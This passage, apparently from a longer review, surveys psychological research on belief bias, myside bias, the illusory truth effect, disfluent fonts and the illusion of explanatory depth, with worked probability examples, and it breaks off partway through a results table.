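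Even that compares people at opposite ends of the scale. Two readers one step either side of the middle would differ by only 0.4 points, less than the difference between a good argument and an inconsistent one. Any such ratio depends on how far apart the readers are and how bad the bad arguments are. The experiments support the weaker claim that strong disagreement about a conclusion can outweigh a serious flaw in the argument for it.

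A larger Finnish study, *Susceptibility to poor arguments* (2024), found a similar pattern with 1,325 participants and 50 short fallacies on cannabis, euthanasia, genetically modified food, immigration and nuclear power. One opposed nuclear power on the grounds that splitting atomic nuclei is unnatural. Participants were told to be objective and consider only how well each claim was justified. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated fallacies that supported their attitudes 2.63 on average and fallacies that opposed them 1.98. The difference is about 1.3 times the typical spread of the scores, which is very large by the usual conventions. But 2.63 is below the middle of the scale, so on average participants thought even the fallacies on their own side were poorly justified.

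Participants also found some flaws easier to see than others. They gave personal attacks the lowest ratings (1.71), followed by appeals to nature (2.19) and circular arguments (2.41). They were most lenient toward appeals to ignorance (2.61) and slippery slope arguments (2.67), which predict bad consequences without good evidence.

Attitudes explained an average of 21.0% of the variation in ratings on each side of a topic, and a combined measure of thinking style and scientific reasoning explained another 7.4%. The analysis entered attitudes first, so it attributed any variation that the two explained jointly to attitudes, which may somewhat exaggerate the difference. People who scored higher on the combined measure were noticeably better at marking down fallacies they agreed with (a correlation of −0.39 with the ratings), but only slightly better with fallacies they disagreed with (−0.11).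 Most people already gave the second group low ratings, so greater skill could not lower them as much.

### Leniency or poorer judgment

The Finnish researchers included strong arguments only as fillers, so their main results don't show whether people are worse at recognising flaws in arguments they agree with or more generous to all such arguments. The same question has divided researchers who study syllogisms.

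Wolfe and Kurby tested this with one-sentence arguments about spanking and television violence. One sound argument was that spanking is ineffective because families who spank their children early have to spank them just as often later. An unsound one was that television violence does not cause real violence because violent programmes contain mostly males. Students had to decide only whether the reason supported the claim.

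In the first experiment, 40 students who had strong views on both topics were more willing to call an argument acceptable when they believed its claim, but no better or worse at telling sound arguments from unsound ones. The second experiment, with 118 students, included people with neutral views, who were no more accurate than the others. A third experiment replicated the main result.

Most of the students found the task hard. In the first experiment, their average d′ was 0.45 for arguments that television causes violence and 0.82 for arguments that it doesn't. Each score was also based on only ten sentences per student, so a modest effect of belief on accuracy could have gone unnoticed.

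The way researchers analyse ratings can also affect what they find. In *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning*, Deans-Browne and Singmann (2023) converted ratings of argument strength into two categories and applied signal detection theory. Unexpectedly, they found that participants distinguished good from bad arguments better when they believed the claims more strongly. They suggested that the model's assumptions may have produced this result. In the 2025 memory study, Deans-Browne and colleagues analysed the ratings directly and found no evidence that the gap in ratings between good and inconsistent arguments changed with belief. The safest conclusion is that belief makes people more lenient toward everyday arguments, but whether it affects their ability to tell good from bad remains uncertain.

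### Believing a conclusion and wanting it to be true

Belief bias, myside bias and motivated reasoning often occur together, but they are distinct. Belief bias can occur without a personal stake, as when people accept the flawed argument that roses are alive. Myside bias is the tendency to favour arguments for one's own position, though some authors, including Baccini and Hartmann, use the term for any influence of prior belief on how people produce or judge arguments. Motivated reasoning is one explanation of such effects, in which people judge arguments in ways that let them reach or keep a conclusion they want.

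A smoker who is convinced that smoking causes cancer but wishes it didn't might read a flawed argument that smoking is harmless. Belief bias should make her judge the argument harshly because she thinks its conclusion is false, while motivated reasoning should make her judge it leniently because she wants the conclusion to be true.

Political experiments seldom separate what people believe from what they want to be true, because people usually want their political beliefs to be right. *Reasoning about climate change* (2023) compared an account based on motivated reasoning with one based on coherence, in which people favour whatever fits their existing beliefs. If people deliberate mainly to defend a preferred side, giving them time to think should have distinctive effects, but the researchers found no effects that only the motivated account could explain. The coherence account correctly predicted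 how deliberation affected judgments of arguments against climate action or climate science. Neither account explained why deliberation had no detectable effect on judgments of arguments for the other side.

Memory offers another explanation that doesn't require a motive. Readers who already believe an argument's conclusion might recall other facts that support it and credit the argument with them. Deans-Browne and colleagues tested this by giving their 112 participants a surprise memory test. If readers had added supporting facts, they should have been more likely to "recognise" statements that fitted their beliefs, including statements they had never seen. There was no such effect overall, and only a small one for inconsistent arguments, a difference of 0.24 points on a six-point confidence scale between the least and most congenial statements. This is too weak and too limited to explain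 the effect of belief on the ratings.

### Why doubting an argument can be reasonable

Using prior belief to judge an argument isn't always a mistake. The defence goes roughly as follows:

1. The conclusion is probably false.
2. A sound argument cannot have a false conclusion.
3. The argument therefore probably contains a false premise or a faulty step.
4. Readers often miss such faults, even when they look for them.
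5. A reader who has found no fault may therefore still reasonably doubt the argument.

The second premise is true by definition, and the third follows from the first two. A reader who gives a conclusion a 10% chance of being true cannot consistently give the argument for it more than a 10% chance of being sound. The low scores in Wolfe and Kurby's experiments support the fourth premise.

The first premise needs more care, because a good argument should raise the reader's initial estimate of how probable its conclusion is. The defence also needs adjusting for everyday arguments, which may be good without being strictly sound. Smoke, for example, is good evidence of fire even when there turns out to be no fire. For these arguments, the defence requires only that good arguments be more common for true conclusions than for false ones.

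A hypothetical example illustrates how this works for sound arguments. Suppose that half of all arguments for true claims are sound, and that no arguments for false claims are. A careful reader accepts every sound argument, but she misses the flaw in 40% of the flawed ones and accepts those too. She reads 1,000 arguments for claims that each have a 90% chance of being true, and 1,000 for claims that each have a 10% chance.

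| | Claims 90% likely | Claims 10% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Sound arguments | 450 | 50 |
| Flawed arguments | 550 | 950 |
| Flawed arguments she passes | 220 | 380 |
| Share of passed arguments that are sound | 67% | 12% |

She checks both groups the same way, yet an argument that passes is far more likely to be sound if its conclusion was plausible to begin with. A pass should still make her somewhat more confident in an implausible conclusion. Of the 430 arguments she passes in the implausible group, 50 are sound and another 20 are flawed arguments for true claims, so the chance that a claim is true rises from 10% to about 16%.

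Deans-Browne and colleagues acknowledge this kind of defence, citing a model by Hahn and Oaksford in which prior belief should have a sizable effect on how good an argument seems, alongside the argument's quality and type. An effect of belief on ratings therefore doesn't by itself show that people are irrational.

### A Bayesian model of myside bias

Baccini and Hartmann go further and try to justify a specific form of myside bias. In their model, b is the probability a reader gives to a claim before hearing an argument. The strength of the argument is a likelihood ratio, x, which is the probability that what the argument states is true if the claim is false, divided by the probability that it is true if the claim is true. An x below 1 supports the claim and an x above 1 counts against it. Bayes' theorem gives the reader's new belief:

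new belief = b / (b + x(1 − b))

In this formula, people with different starting beliefs end up with different final beliefs, but x is the same for all of them. Myside bias means that they also disagree about how strong the argument is. Baccini and Hartmann represent this by replacing x with a perceived ratio:

x′ = x × 2(1 − b)^γ / (b^γ + (1 − b)^γ)

The parameter γ lies between 0 and 1 and controls how the distortion varies with b. At b = 0.5 there is no distortion. As b rises, supporting arguments seem stronger and opposing ones weaker. The table uses invented values of γ = 0.5 and x = 0.5, which makes the argument's content twice as probable if the claim is true as if it is false.

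| Belief before | Perceived x′ | Belief after, without bias | Belief after, with bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.75 | 18% | 13% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 67% | 67% |
| 90% | 0.25 | 95% | 97% |

The effect on opposing arguments is more striking. If the reader who starts at 90% reads a counterargument with x = 2, her perceived ratio is 1, so she treats the counterargument as irrelevant and stays at 90%. An unbiased reader with the same starting belief would drop to 82%.

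To justify the formula, Baccini and Hartmann suppose that an argument also prompts the reader to ask whether the claim fits her background beliefs. If it does, she has a second piece of evidence. They assume this evidence is independent of the argument given whether the claim is true, so the two likelihood ratios multiply. With suitable probabilities for the second piece of evidence, the product equals x′, and the bias is a correct response to everything the reader has learned.

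This requires the fit with background beliefs to be new evidence. Baccini and Hartmann accept that this fit also helps set the reader's starting belief, but say that she is now considering it in light of the argument. If she is only consulting the same beliefs again, she is counting them twice, and will do so with each new argument she hears.

In the model, the order of arguments also matters. With γ = 0.5, a reader who starts at 50% and hears an argument with x = 0.5 and then one with x = 2 ends at about 55%. In the opposite order, she ends at about 46%. An unbiased reader would return to 50% either way. Baccini and Hartmann present this as a prediction for experiments to test, but it also gives reason to doubt that the bias is rational, since the reader hears the same two arguments in both cases.

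### Where the defence fails

A false conclusion means that something is wrong with the argument, but the fault may lie in a premise. Disbelieving the conclusion is therefore not a good reason to reject an argument when the task is to judge only the inference. In experiments on syllogisms, researchers tell people to assume that the premises are true, even when they aren't. In a 1983 experiment, a student who rejected a valid argument concluding that some cigarettes are not addictive may have been right to doubt the conclusion, but it did follow from the premises.

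Some psychologists object that people normally reason from premises they are unsure of. *What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?* makes this point and reports that people's inferences were mostly more consistent with probability theory than chance would predict, whether or not the premises were believable. This may make belief bias a less serious failing in daily life, but it doesn't make biased answers correct when the question is whether a conclusion follows from premises taken as given.

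The defence also gives much better grounds for doubting arguments than for accepting them. An argument can be no more likely to be sound than its conclusion is to be true, so an improbable conclusion is a reason for doubt. But a probable conclusion doesn't guarantee any minimum chance of soundness, because people can give bad arguments for true claims. The plausible arguments in the first table did well only because half of the arguments for true claims were sound. If a writer gave only flawed arguments for true claims, readers could not use the plausibility of the conclusions to judge the reasoning. A plausible conclusion also cannot excuse a visible flaw, such as evidence that contradicts the claim.

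Finally, the starting belief may be wrong. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* says that whether it is reasonable to rely on prior beliefs depends on where they came from, and favours doing so when they rest on plenty of reliable evidence. Suppose that the claims the reader thinks 10% likely are in fact 90% likely. She will give an argument that passes her check a 12% chance of being sound when the true figure is 67%, and so discount the arguments that could have corrected her. Two people with opposite views on a factual question can both reason this way and find each other's arguments suspect, although at least one of them started from a false belief.

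## Ease of reading, repetition and judged truth

Readers with no opinion about a claim still notice how easily they took it in. Psychologists call this felt ease processing fluency, and many think people treat it as a sign of truth. If they are right, a writer could make a claim more credible by printing it clearly or repeating it, without giving readers any better reason to believe it.

Most experiments on how repetition and ease of reading affect judged truth ask people to judge single statements, usually trivia. The results still matter for arguments, because premises and conclusions are statements too. A reader who accepts a false premise can reason correctly to a false conclusion. People also accept flawed arguments more readily when they believe the conclusion, so anything that makes a conclusion feel truer should make bad arguments for it easier to accept.

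### The claim that all kinds of ease work alike

Perceptual fluency is the ease of taking in a text's physical form, which is high for dark letters on a white page. Conceptual fluency is the ease of grasping its meaning, which improves when the reader has met the idea before. Schwarz (2020) reviews how ease affects judgments of popularity, trust, risk, truth and beauty.

Experiments have linked higher ratings of truth to repetition, strong contrast between letters and background, clear fonts and, for aphorisms, rhyme. Later tests have supported some of these links much more strongly than others. For years, though, researchers treated these sources of ease as interchangeable. Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*, quote a 2009 review by Adam Alter and Daniel Oppenheimer, which held that "fluency exerts the same influence on judgments independently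 of how it is generated". On that view, good evidence for one source of ease would count as evidence for the others.

### Colour contrast

Much of the case that statements seem truer when they are easier to read, an effect of perceptual fluency, started with Reber and Schwarz's *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth* (1999). They asked 229 undergraduates to judge 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B", half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some statements appeared on a white screen in red or blue, which were easy to see, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to see. Students called statements true more often when the colour was easy to see.

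Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, put the difference at d = 0.13, below the level usually called small. Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke (2008) reported a larger effect of 0.51. They proposed that people respond to ease mainly when they don't expect it, as when a clear statement follows several faint ones. Silva and colleagues also cite effects of 1.09 to 1.65 from an experiment by Christian Unkelbach, but he had first trained participants, with feedback, on statements whose colour contrast indicated whether they were true. The participants may have been applying what they had just learned.

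Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, retested the 2008 finding in two online studies, one preregistered. They varied how many faint or clear statements appeared in a row before the contrast changed, and in one condition they had participants calibrate their screens first. Participants read the clear statements faster but did not believe them more, whether or not the change was unexpected. Aktepe and Heck combined their results with the published studies in a meta-analysis and concluded that the effect may be less robust than researchers had thought.

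Belief didn't change even though reading times showed that the clear text was easier to read, which makes these null results more informative.

### Contrast and repetition in the same experiment

Vogel and colleagues compared the two sources directly. In their first experiment, 264 people read 28 trivia statements and rated how interesting each one was. They then saw 56 statements, half of them new and half paraphrases of ones they had read. For example, "The second of Gulliver's travels led to Brobdingnag" became a sentence saying that Brobdingnag was the second place Gulliver visited. The paraphrases kept the idea familiar but changed most of the words. Half of the new statements and half of the paraphrases appeared in strong contrast, and the rest appeared in weak contrast. Some participants rated how true the statements were, and the others rated how pretty they looked.

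In the second experiment, 102 people saw each statement for five seconds and only then learned whether to rate its truth or its looks. The table gives the differences in average ratings, which ran from 1 to 6.

| | Truth, first experiment | Truth, second experiment | Looks, first experiment | Looks, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated minus new | 0.43 | 0.82 | No reliable difference | 0.16 |
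| Strong contrast minus weak | 0.10 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 1.28 |

Repeating the content affected judged truth three to four times as much as contrast did, while contrast had far more effect on judgments of appearance. People evidently don't respond to a general feeling of ease. Vogel and colleagues suggest that people use whichever kind of ease seems relevant to the question, and that contrast might have more influence when they have no better basis for judging.

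Contrast had a small effect on truth ratings in both experiments, unlike in Aktepe and Heck's studies. Part of this effect could be due to illegible text. The weak contrast was very weak, and some participants may have been unable to read the statements and answered near the middle of the scale. Average truth ratings were above the middle, so this alone would have lowered the scores of faint statements. It might also explain why contrast mattered more in the second experiment, where the text disappeared after five seconds.

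People seem able to tell the ease of reading high-contrast text from the ease that comes with repetition when statements vary in both. Unkelbach's earlier training experiments had suggested that they can't. In one, he trained participants to treat faint text as a sign of truth by showing them false statements in strong contrast and true ones in weak contrast. They then applied the lesson to repetition and judged new statements truer than repeated ones. Silva and colleagues used the same training, but then showed people statements that varied in both contrast and repetition. These participants applied the lesson only to contrast and still judged repeated statements truer.

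### Concrete wording

Hansen and Wänke reported in 2010 that people judge trivia to be truer when the wording is concrete than when it is abstract. Henderson (2021), in *Dispelling illusions of truth*, describes two preregistered experiments, first published in 2019, that tried to replicate this with Hansen's help. The effect sizes were about 0.1, with margins of error that included zero, and neither exceeded the smallest effect the researchers had decided would be of interest. Henderson concludes that there is considerable reason to doubt this effect and to be sceptical of other truth effects that depend on subtle changes to a text. Later studies of colour contrast are consistent with that scepticism.

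### Whether hard fonts make people think harder

If easy text makes readers more likely to agree, hard text might make them more critical. Alter, Oppenheimer and two colleagues reported in 2007 that it does. They gave 40 Princeton students the Cognitive Reflection Test, which has three questions with tempting wrong answers, in either an ordinary font or one that was hard to read. The average score was 1.90 out of 3 with the ordinary font and 2.45 with the hard one. Alter and colleagues proposed that students mistook the difficulty of reading the questions for difficulty in the questions themselves, and so took more care.

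This would have been a very easy way to protect against bad reasoning, and at least three bestselling books repeated the finding. Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, pooled the experiment with 16 attempts to replicate it, for a total of 7,367 people. People averaged 1.43 correct answers with an ordinary font and 1.42 with a hard-to-read one. The margin of error for the difference ran from 0.06 fewer correct answers to 0.05 more, which rules out a benefit as large as the original one. Only the first of the 17 experiments had found a significant improvement.

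Meyer and colleagues traced that improvement to the question about machines making widgets. Sixteen of the 20 students with the hard font got it right, but only four of the 20 with the ordinary font did. In another sample of 300 Princeton students, half got it right. If half of the ordinary-font group had also got it right, the difference between the groups would not have been statistically significant. The hard font probably looked helpful because the students who read the ordinary one happened to do unusually badly.

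Alter and Oppenheimer later suggested that hard fonts help only people capable of solving the problems. Meyer and colleagues found no sign of this. In four experiments at Yale, the average score was 2.16 with an ordinary font and 2.09 with a hard one. The hard font also didn't help the 2,145 people who could solve all three problems after learning that the tempting answers were wrong. People took slightly longer with the hard font, about 53 seconds compared with 50, but they may have spent the extra time just making out the words.

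The 2007 paper also reported that a hard-to-read font improved people's answers to syllogisms in which logic and belief conflict. That result came from only two syllogisms, after Alter and colleagues had excluded four similar ones that didn't show the effect, saying that scores were too close to the top or bottom of the range. Meyer and colleagues list one later study that found a benefit and four that did not. FORRT's *Overcoming intuition* reports that the effect was −0.03, compared with 0.64 in the original, in a much larger 2018 test by Many Labs 2, a project in which many laboratories repeat the same experiments.

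In a 2014 study by Trippas and colleagues, one of the failed replications, half of the 76 students read syllogisms in a pale grey script font. These students were worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones, with a discriminability of 0.51 compared with 0.92 for the others. If the task had been to pick the valid syllogism from a pair, these scores would correspond to 64% and 74% correct. The study was small and Many Labs 2 found no comparable loss, so this is weak evidence that hard-to-read fonts impair reasoning, but it does count against the idea that they improve it.

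The same data don't suggest that easy text makes arguments feel sound. If it did, students who struggled with the script font should have been stricter about accepting arguments than students who read the ordinary font. Averaged over believable and unbelievable conclusions, their criterion was −0.27, compared with −0.22 for the ordinary font, where a lower number means more lenient. The font also made no clear difference to how much a conclusion's believability swayed students.

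Framing, the tendency to choose differently when the same outcomes are described as gains or as losses, is a partial exception. In *A hard-to-read font reduces the framing effect in a large sample*, Korn, Ries and colleagues (2017) found no reliable effect of hard-to-read fonts on four framing problems, but did find that they reduced the framing effect in a large sample. Hard-to-read fonts may also help people remember what they read, though Meyer and colleagues note that some studies did not find this.

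### Repetition

The evidence for repetition is much stronger. *That's just like, your opinion, man* describes the first study, which Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino published in 1977. They had people judge statements such as "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies", which is false. Two and four weeks later, the same people judged another set of statements, some new and some repeated. They rated the repeated statements as more valid, whether or not they were true. Psychologists now call this the illusory truth effect.

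*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. The average effect of repetition on judged truth was 0.57 before correction (reported in the supplement) and 0.37 after correction for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects. At 0.37, about 64% of ratings for repeated statements would be above the average rating for new ones.

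The exact size of the effect is less certain than these figures suggest. Many papers left out information needed to calculate an effect size, so Ye and colleagues had to estimate the standard deviation for 136 of their 366 effects, and the correlation between ratings of repeated and new statements for 282. Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021) abandoned a planned meta-analysis because of similar gaps and instead catalogued the studies in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*.

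When Ye and colleagues tried higher and lower estimates for the missing numbers, the corrected effect stayed between 0.35 and 0.44, so some repetition effect is hard to doubt. *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)* (2026) presents the individual responses of 12,249 participants from 59 studies in a common format, which could reduce the guesswork.

### What makes the effect larger or smaller

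Results varied widely between studies, and Ye and colleagues looked for the reasons. The table gives some of their corrected averages. The studies in different rows also differed in other ways, so we can't tell from the table alone what caused the averages to differ.

| Feature of the study | Average effect (g) | Number of effects |
|---|---|---|
| People only read or heard the statements at first | 0.47 | 73 |
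| People did an unrelated task, such as rating interest | 0.42 | 213 |
| People judged the statements' truth at first | 0.10 | 78 |
| No sign of whether each statement was true | 0.43 | 287 |
| A cue that the statement was true | 0.70 | 33 |
| A cue that the statement was false | −0.18 | 40 |
| Trivia and other ordinary statements | 0.41 | 309 |
| News headlines | 0.17 | 43 |
| Opinions and marketing claims | 0.47 | 12 |
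| Same wording both times | 0.36 | 350 |
| Same meaning in different words | 0.63 | 16 |

The effect of repetition on judged truth seems to depend heavily on what people do when they first see a claim. The effect was close to zero when they had to judge the claim's truth straight away, and this difference remained after Ye and colleagues accounted for the other features they had recorded. Judging truth may prompt people to recall what they know. But people may also repeat their earlier answers to stay consistent, which would hide the effect without preventing it. Ye and colleagues report that the protection seems to fade after about two days.

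General warnings that some statements were false made no reliable difference, whether given before the first reading or before the final judgment. Information about particular statements worked better. When researchers told people after the first phase which statements were false, the average effect was −0.90, meaning people believed those statements less than new ones. When researchers only attached a label to the false statements, the average effect was 0.27. These averages come from only seven and five effects, respectively, so the gap between them may be misleading.

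Repetition raised the judged truth of true statements by 0.46 and of false ones by 0.33, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In signal detection terms, repetition seems to make people more willing to accept claims, with little effect on their ability to tell true ones from false ones. This applies when true and false claims are repeated equally often. If most of the repeated claims are false, repetition will raise belief in false claims more than in true ones, and people will do worse at telling them apart.

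The influence of delay is hard to judge by comparing studies. In the meta-analysis, the average effect was 0.46 with no delay and 0.25 after more than a week, but the differences were inconsistent once Ye and colleagues took other features into account. Henderson tested the question in a single longitudinal study, measuring the effect immediately and after a day, a week and a month, and found that it shrank as the delay grew.

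De keersmaecker (2019) found that the effect of repetition on judged truth did not depend on cognitive ability, thinking style or how much people dislike uncertainty. With belief bias, by contrast, less able reasoners relied much more on whether a conclusion was believable.

Henderson and colleagues' catalogue shows how narrow the evidence is. About 75% of the 181 studies they found used trivia, 82% repeated the statements word for word, and more than half tested students. All the published work came from 12 Western countries. In 85% of the studies, people encountered each statement only once before the final test. Ye and colleagues excluded conditions with more exposures, so their average provides little evidence about a slogan that someone has heard fifty times.

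### Whether knowledge protects people

In 2015, Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that repetition made people more inclined to believe statements, even ones that contradicted things they knew. They proposed a model in which fluency takes priority over knowledge. *Rethinking Knowledge’s Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) has since reopened the question of whether knowledge protects people from the effect.

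Evidence that repetition raises the ratings of statements people know to be false doesn't establish that people neglect their knowledge when a statement feels familiar. Someone who knows that the Pacific is the largest ocean might change her rating of "The Atlantic is the largest ocean" from "definitely false" to "probably false" after reading it twice. Repetition has affected her rating, but she is still using what she knows.

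Checking what participants know is also difficult, and only 15 of the 181 studies in the catalogue did so. Researchers often rely on lists of statements that earlier groups found hard, but Henderson and colleagues cite a study in which participants correctly answered 36% of the supposedly unknown items. Ye and colleagues note that repetition has not reliably raised belief in extremely implausible statements.

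### Why repetition makes claims seem true

The usual explanation for why repeated statements seem truer is that they are easier to process and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth. Alternatively, Christian Unkelbach and Sarah Rom argued in 2017 that a statement seems true when the things it mentions are linked in memory in a way that fits the statement. Reading a statement creates or strengthens those links, so it fits better the next time.

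Contradictory statements can help separate the two explanations. Vogel and colleagues describe an experiment in which people first read that *Othello* was Verdi's last opera and later read that it was *Falstaff*. They responded to the second statement faster than they otherwise would have, because most of it was familiar, but they were less likely to believe it. If ease alone produced belief, they should have believed it more.

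Vogel and colleagues reply that response times reflect both how easily people see the words and how easily they fit the meaning into what they already know, and that only the second should affect judged truth. This may be right, but it makes the fluency explanation very similar to its rival and abandons the original claim that any source of ease makes a statement seem truer. On either explanation, a writer raises judged truth more by repeating an idea than by improving the typeface.

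### Repeating whole arguments

Repeating an argument can make its claim more familiar, but it also gives readers another chance to find a flaw in its reasoning. Moons, Mackie and Garcia-Marques tested this in 2009 by showing people weak and strong persuasive arguments once or twice. In all three studies, repetition increased agreement with both kinds of argument when people gave the content little thought. When people thought about it more carefully, repetition did not increase agreement with the weak arguments.

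These studies measured agreement, so they don't show whether repetition improved people's opinion of the reasoning or only of the claim. They suggest that repetition helps bad arguments most among inattentive readers. That fits the finding that repetition affects people much less when they judge a statement's truth at the first reading, since both results depend on whether readers evaluate the content.

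A circular argument repeats its conclusion in other words as the reason for it. In the experiments by Vogel and colleagues, participants judged paraphrases of earlier statements truer than new statements, so restating a claim as its own support might make it more believable. The effect may be weaker when both versions appear side by side and readers can see the repetition. People in the Finnish study of fallacies rated circular arguments low on average, so many readers evidently notice the repetition.

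### When ease is a fair guide to truth

Relying on familiarity could be sensible if true claims tend to be more familiar than false ones. Silva and colleagues list several reasons to think they are, including that people mostly try to say what they believe is true, and that many questions have only one correct answer but many wrong ones. Suppose 100 people tell you when a bridge opened. Sixty know the year, and the other 40 guess, spreading their answers evenly over 20 wrong years. You will hear the right year 60 times and each wrong year only twice, so the most familiar answer is the best one even though 40% of the speakers are wrong.

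True statements may feel easier to process than false ones even without repetition, since people respond to them faster. This could be because true statements fit what people already know. However, response speed is only an indirect measure of felt ease, and a false statement that fits a common misconception should feel easy too.

*The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* gives a formal version of the defence. Its model shows that believing repeated claims more makes people's beliefs more accurate when a source is generally truthful but sometimes makes mistakes. A simple calculation shows how this can work. Suppose a yes-or-no question starts out evenly balanced, and a source answers it correctly 80% of the time. After one answer, the chance that it is right is 80%. If the source works out the answer afresh and gives the same one again, the chance becomes:

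(0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.64 / 0.68 ≈ 94%

This works only if the two mistakes would have been independent. If the source is just reading out its earlier answer, the second statement adds no evidence and the chance stays at 80%. Likewise, ten websites that copy a single report add no evidence beyond the report itself. In the bridge example, repetition is also weaker evidence if the 40 people who don't know the year all learned the same wrong one. If they outnumber the people who know it, the wrong year will be the most common answer.

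In most laboratory studies, the researchers decide which statements to repeat without regard to truth, so repetition is no evidence that a statement is true. Participants who rely on it are making a mistake, though perhaps by following a habit that serves them well elsewhere. The habit becomes harmful when someone repeats claims because they want others to believe them. A reader who doesn't know how a claim became familiar can't tell which of these situations she is in.

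Ease of reading is a poor guide to whether an argument supports a claim, even where it is a good guide to whether the claim is true. A valid argument may need several difficult steps, and leaving one out can make the argument easier to follow. Readers do not always favour easy text, since technical language can impress them while making a text harder to understand.

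## The illusion of explanatory depth

Readers might also accept an explanation because they feel they understand it. Most people think they know how a zipper works until someone asks them what makes the teeth lock together and why they stay locked once the slider has passed. In the illusion of explanatory depth, people overestimate how well they understand something, and the gap shows when they try to explain how it works. The illusion concerns people's own knowledge, so evidence for it doesn't establish that they accept bad explanations from others. Researchers have tested that claim much less often.

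### The basic experiment

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil gave the illusion its name in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* and Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, describe the procedure:

1. Participants learn to rate understanding from 1 to 7, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rate how well they understand a list of items. Rozenblit and Keil used 48, including zippers and can openers.
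3. They write a step-by-step explanation of how a few of the items work, saying how each step causes the next, and then rate their understanding of those items again.
4. They answer a question that requires knowing the mechanism, such as how pulling the handle of an air pump makes air enter the chamber, and give another rating.
5. They read an expert's explanation and rate how well they understood the item before reading it, and how well they understand it now.

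Rozenblit and Keil's participants rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items than before. Many later studies treat this drop as the size of the illusion without checking either rating against a test of understanding. The second rating does seem to depend partly on how well the explanation went. In *The Transferability of Explanation-Induced Knowledge Reassessment* (Wilson and Marsh, 2024), students who gave poorer explanations of household devices lowered their ratings more.

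The size of the fall in ratings varies a good deal. In *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, Wilson reports a reliable fall among 51 people for four of five devices. The effect sizes were 0.37 for a can opener, 0.65 for piano keys, 0.67 for a zipper and 0.83 for a car's ignition. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) ran three larger online experiments and found effects of only 0.11 to 0.20 for the item people had explained.

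Part of this gap comes from how the effects were calculated. Wilson appears to have divided the average fall by the spread of people's changes, while Meyers and colleagues divided it by the spread of the ratings themselves. On Wilson's measure, the online effects would be about 0.16 to 0.31, which is still smaller. There is little doubt about the basic finding, though. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) found it again for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 people.

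### Mechanisms, facts, stories and procedures

Rozenblit and Keil concluded that the illusion is not just general overconfidence, which should make people overrate every kind of knowledge. They tested this by repeating the experiment with facts such as national capitals, stories such as film plots, and procedures such as cooking pasta. According to Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, ratings fell much less for facts and stories than for devices, and did not fall for procedures.

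One plausible reason for the difference is that people can check some kinds of knowledge quickly. Someone who wonders whether she knows the capital of Peru either thinks of a name or doesn't. She can also run through the steps of cooking pasta in a few seconds. Her understanding of how a toilet flushes is harder to check, because she can picture the handle and the rushing water without noticing that she doesn't know what happens in between.

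Later findings on where the illusion occurs are mixed. *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, a dissertation from the University of Waterloo, reports a fall in self-rated understanding for familiar film plots, contrary to the 2002 result, but again none for common procedures. In another of its experiments, which included procedures among the items, people showed no illusion. Meyers and colleagues think it is still unclear whether the illusion is separate from general overconfidence. The exception for procedures is the best evidence that it is separate, because general overconfidence should affect them too.

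### Why people overrate their understanding

People easily mistake knowing what a device does for knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to connect a phone to a Bluetooth speaker who asks, "How does this work?" They want instructions, not an explanation of short-range radio. People who rate their understanding of a zipper may likewise be thinking about how well they can use one.

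Silk-Eglit and Kurtz tested whether the illusion comes from confusion about the question, using 83 students, a zipper and a manual air pump. Some students rated their general understanding, and others rated how well they understood the physical workings. Ratings fell less in the second group, by an effect size of 0.60, and for the pump the illusion disappeared. But confusion can't be the full explanation, because ratings still fell in the second and third experiments by Meyers and colleagues, who told everyone in advance to rate their ability to state how each step causes the next.

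Silk-Eglit and Kurtz also considered that people might know more than they write down. They had some students compare each device with similar ones before explaining it, hoping this would help them describe more of the mechanism. The explanations stayed shallow, and these students' ratings fell more than those of students who made no comparison.

Another explanation is that people confuse their own knowledge with what others know. Almost everyone knows that humans need oxygen, but few can say why, and Wilson notes that we say both groups "know" it. In a 2016 study by Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb, people rated their understanding of invented phenomena higher when they read that scientists understood the phenomena and that the information was easily accessible, even though they had learned nothing about the mechanisms.

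Meyers and colleagues list several other possible explanations for the illusion. People may attend to a device's visible parts and overlook the hidden ones. They may overrate knowledge that they think they ought to have, which would explain why they overestimate their understanding of inflation more than of the stock market. They may think about objects too abstractly to notice what is missing. Körner and colleagues tested this last idea indirectly through feelings of power, which psychologists have linked to abstract thinking. Feeling powerful increased general overconfidence but had little effect on the illusion.

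### Explaining one thing and doubting another

The usual account of the experiment is that explaining reveals specific gaps. Someone who tries to describe how a zipper works discovers that she doesn't know what the slider does, so she lowers her rating of how well she understands zippers, but she has no reason to lower her rating for an unrelated topic such as snow.

Meyers and colleagues tested this by asking people to rate six items, explain one of them, and then rate all six again. The first two experiments used only mechanical devices. The third used two devices, two natural phenomena (snow and earthquakes) and two economic questions, such as how trade with China affects the average American. In the second and third experiments, a comparison group copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining an item. The table gives the average fall in ratings, in points on the seven-point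 scale.

| Experiment | The item people explained | Items they did not explain | All items, after copying text |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (240 people) | 0.39 | 0.54 | No such group |
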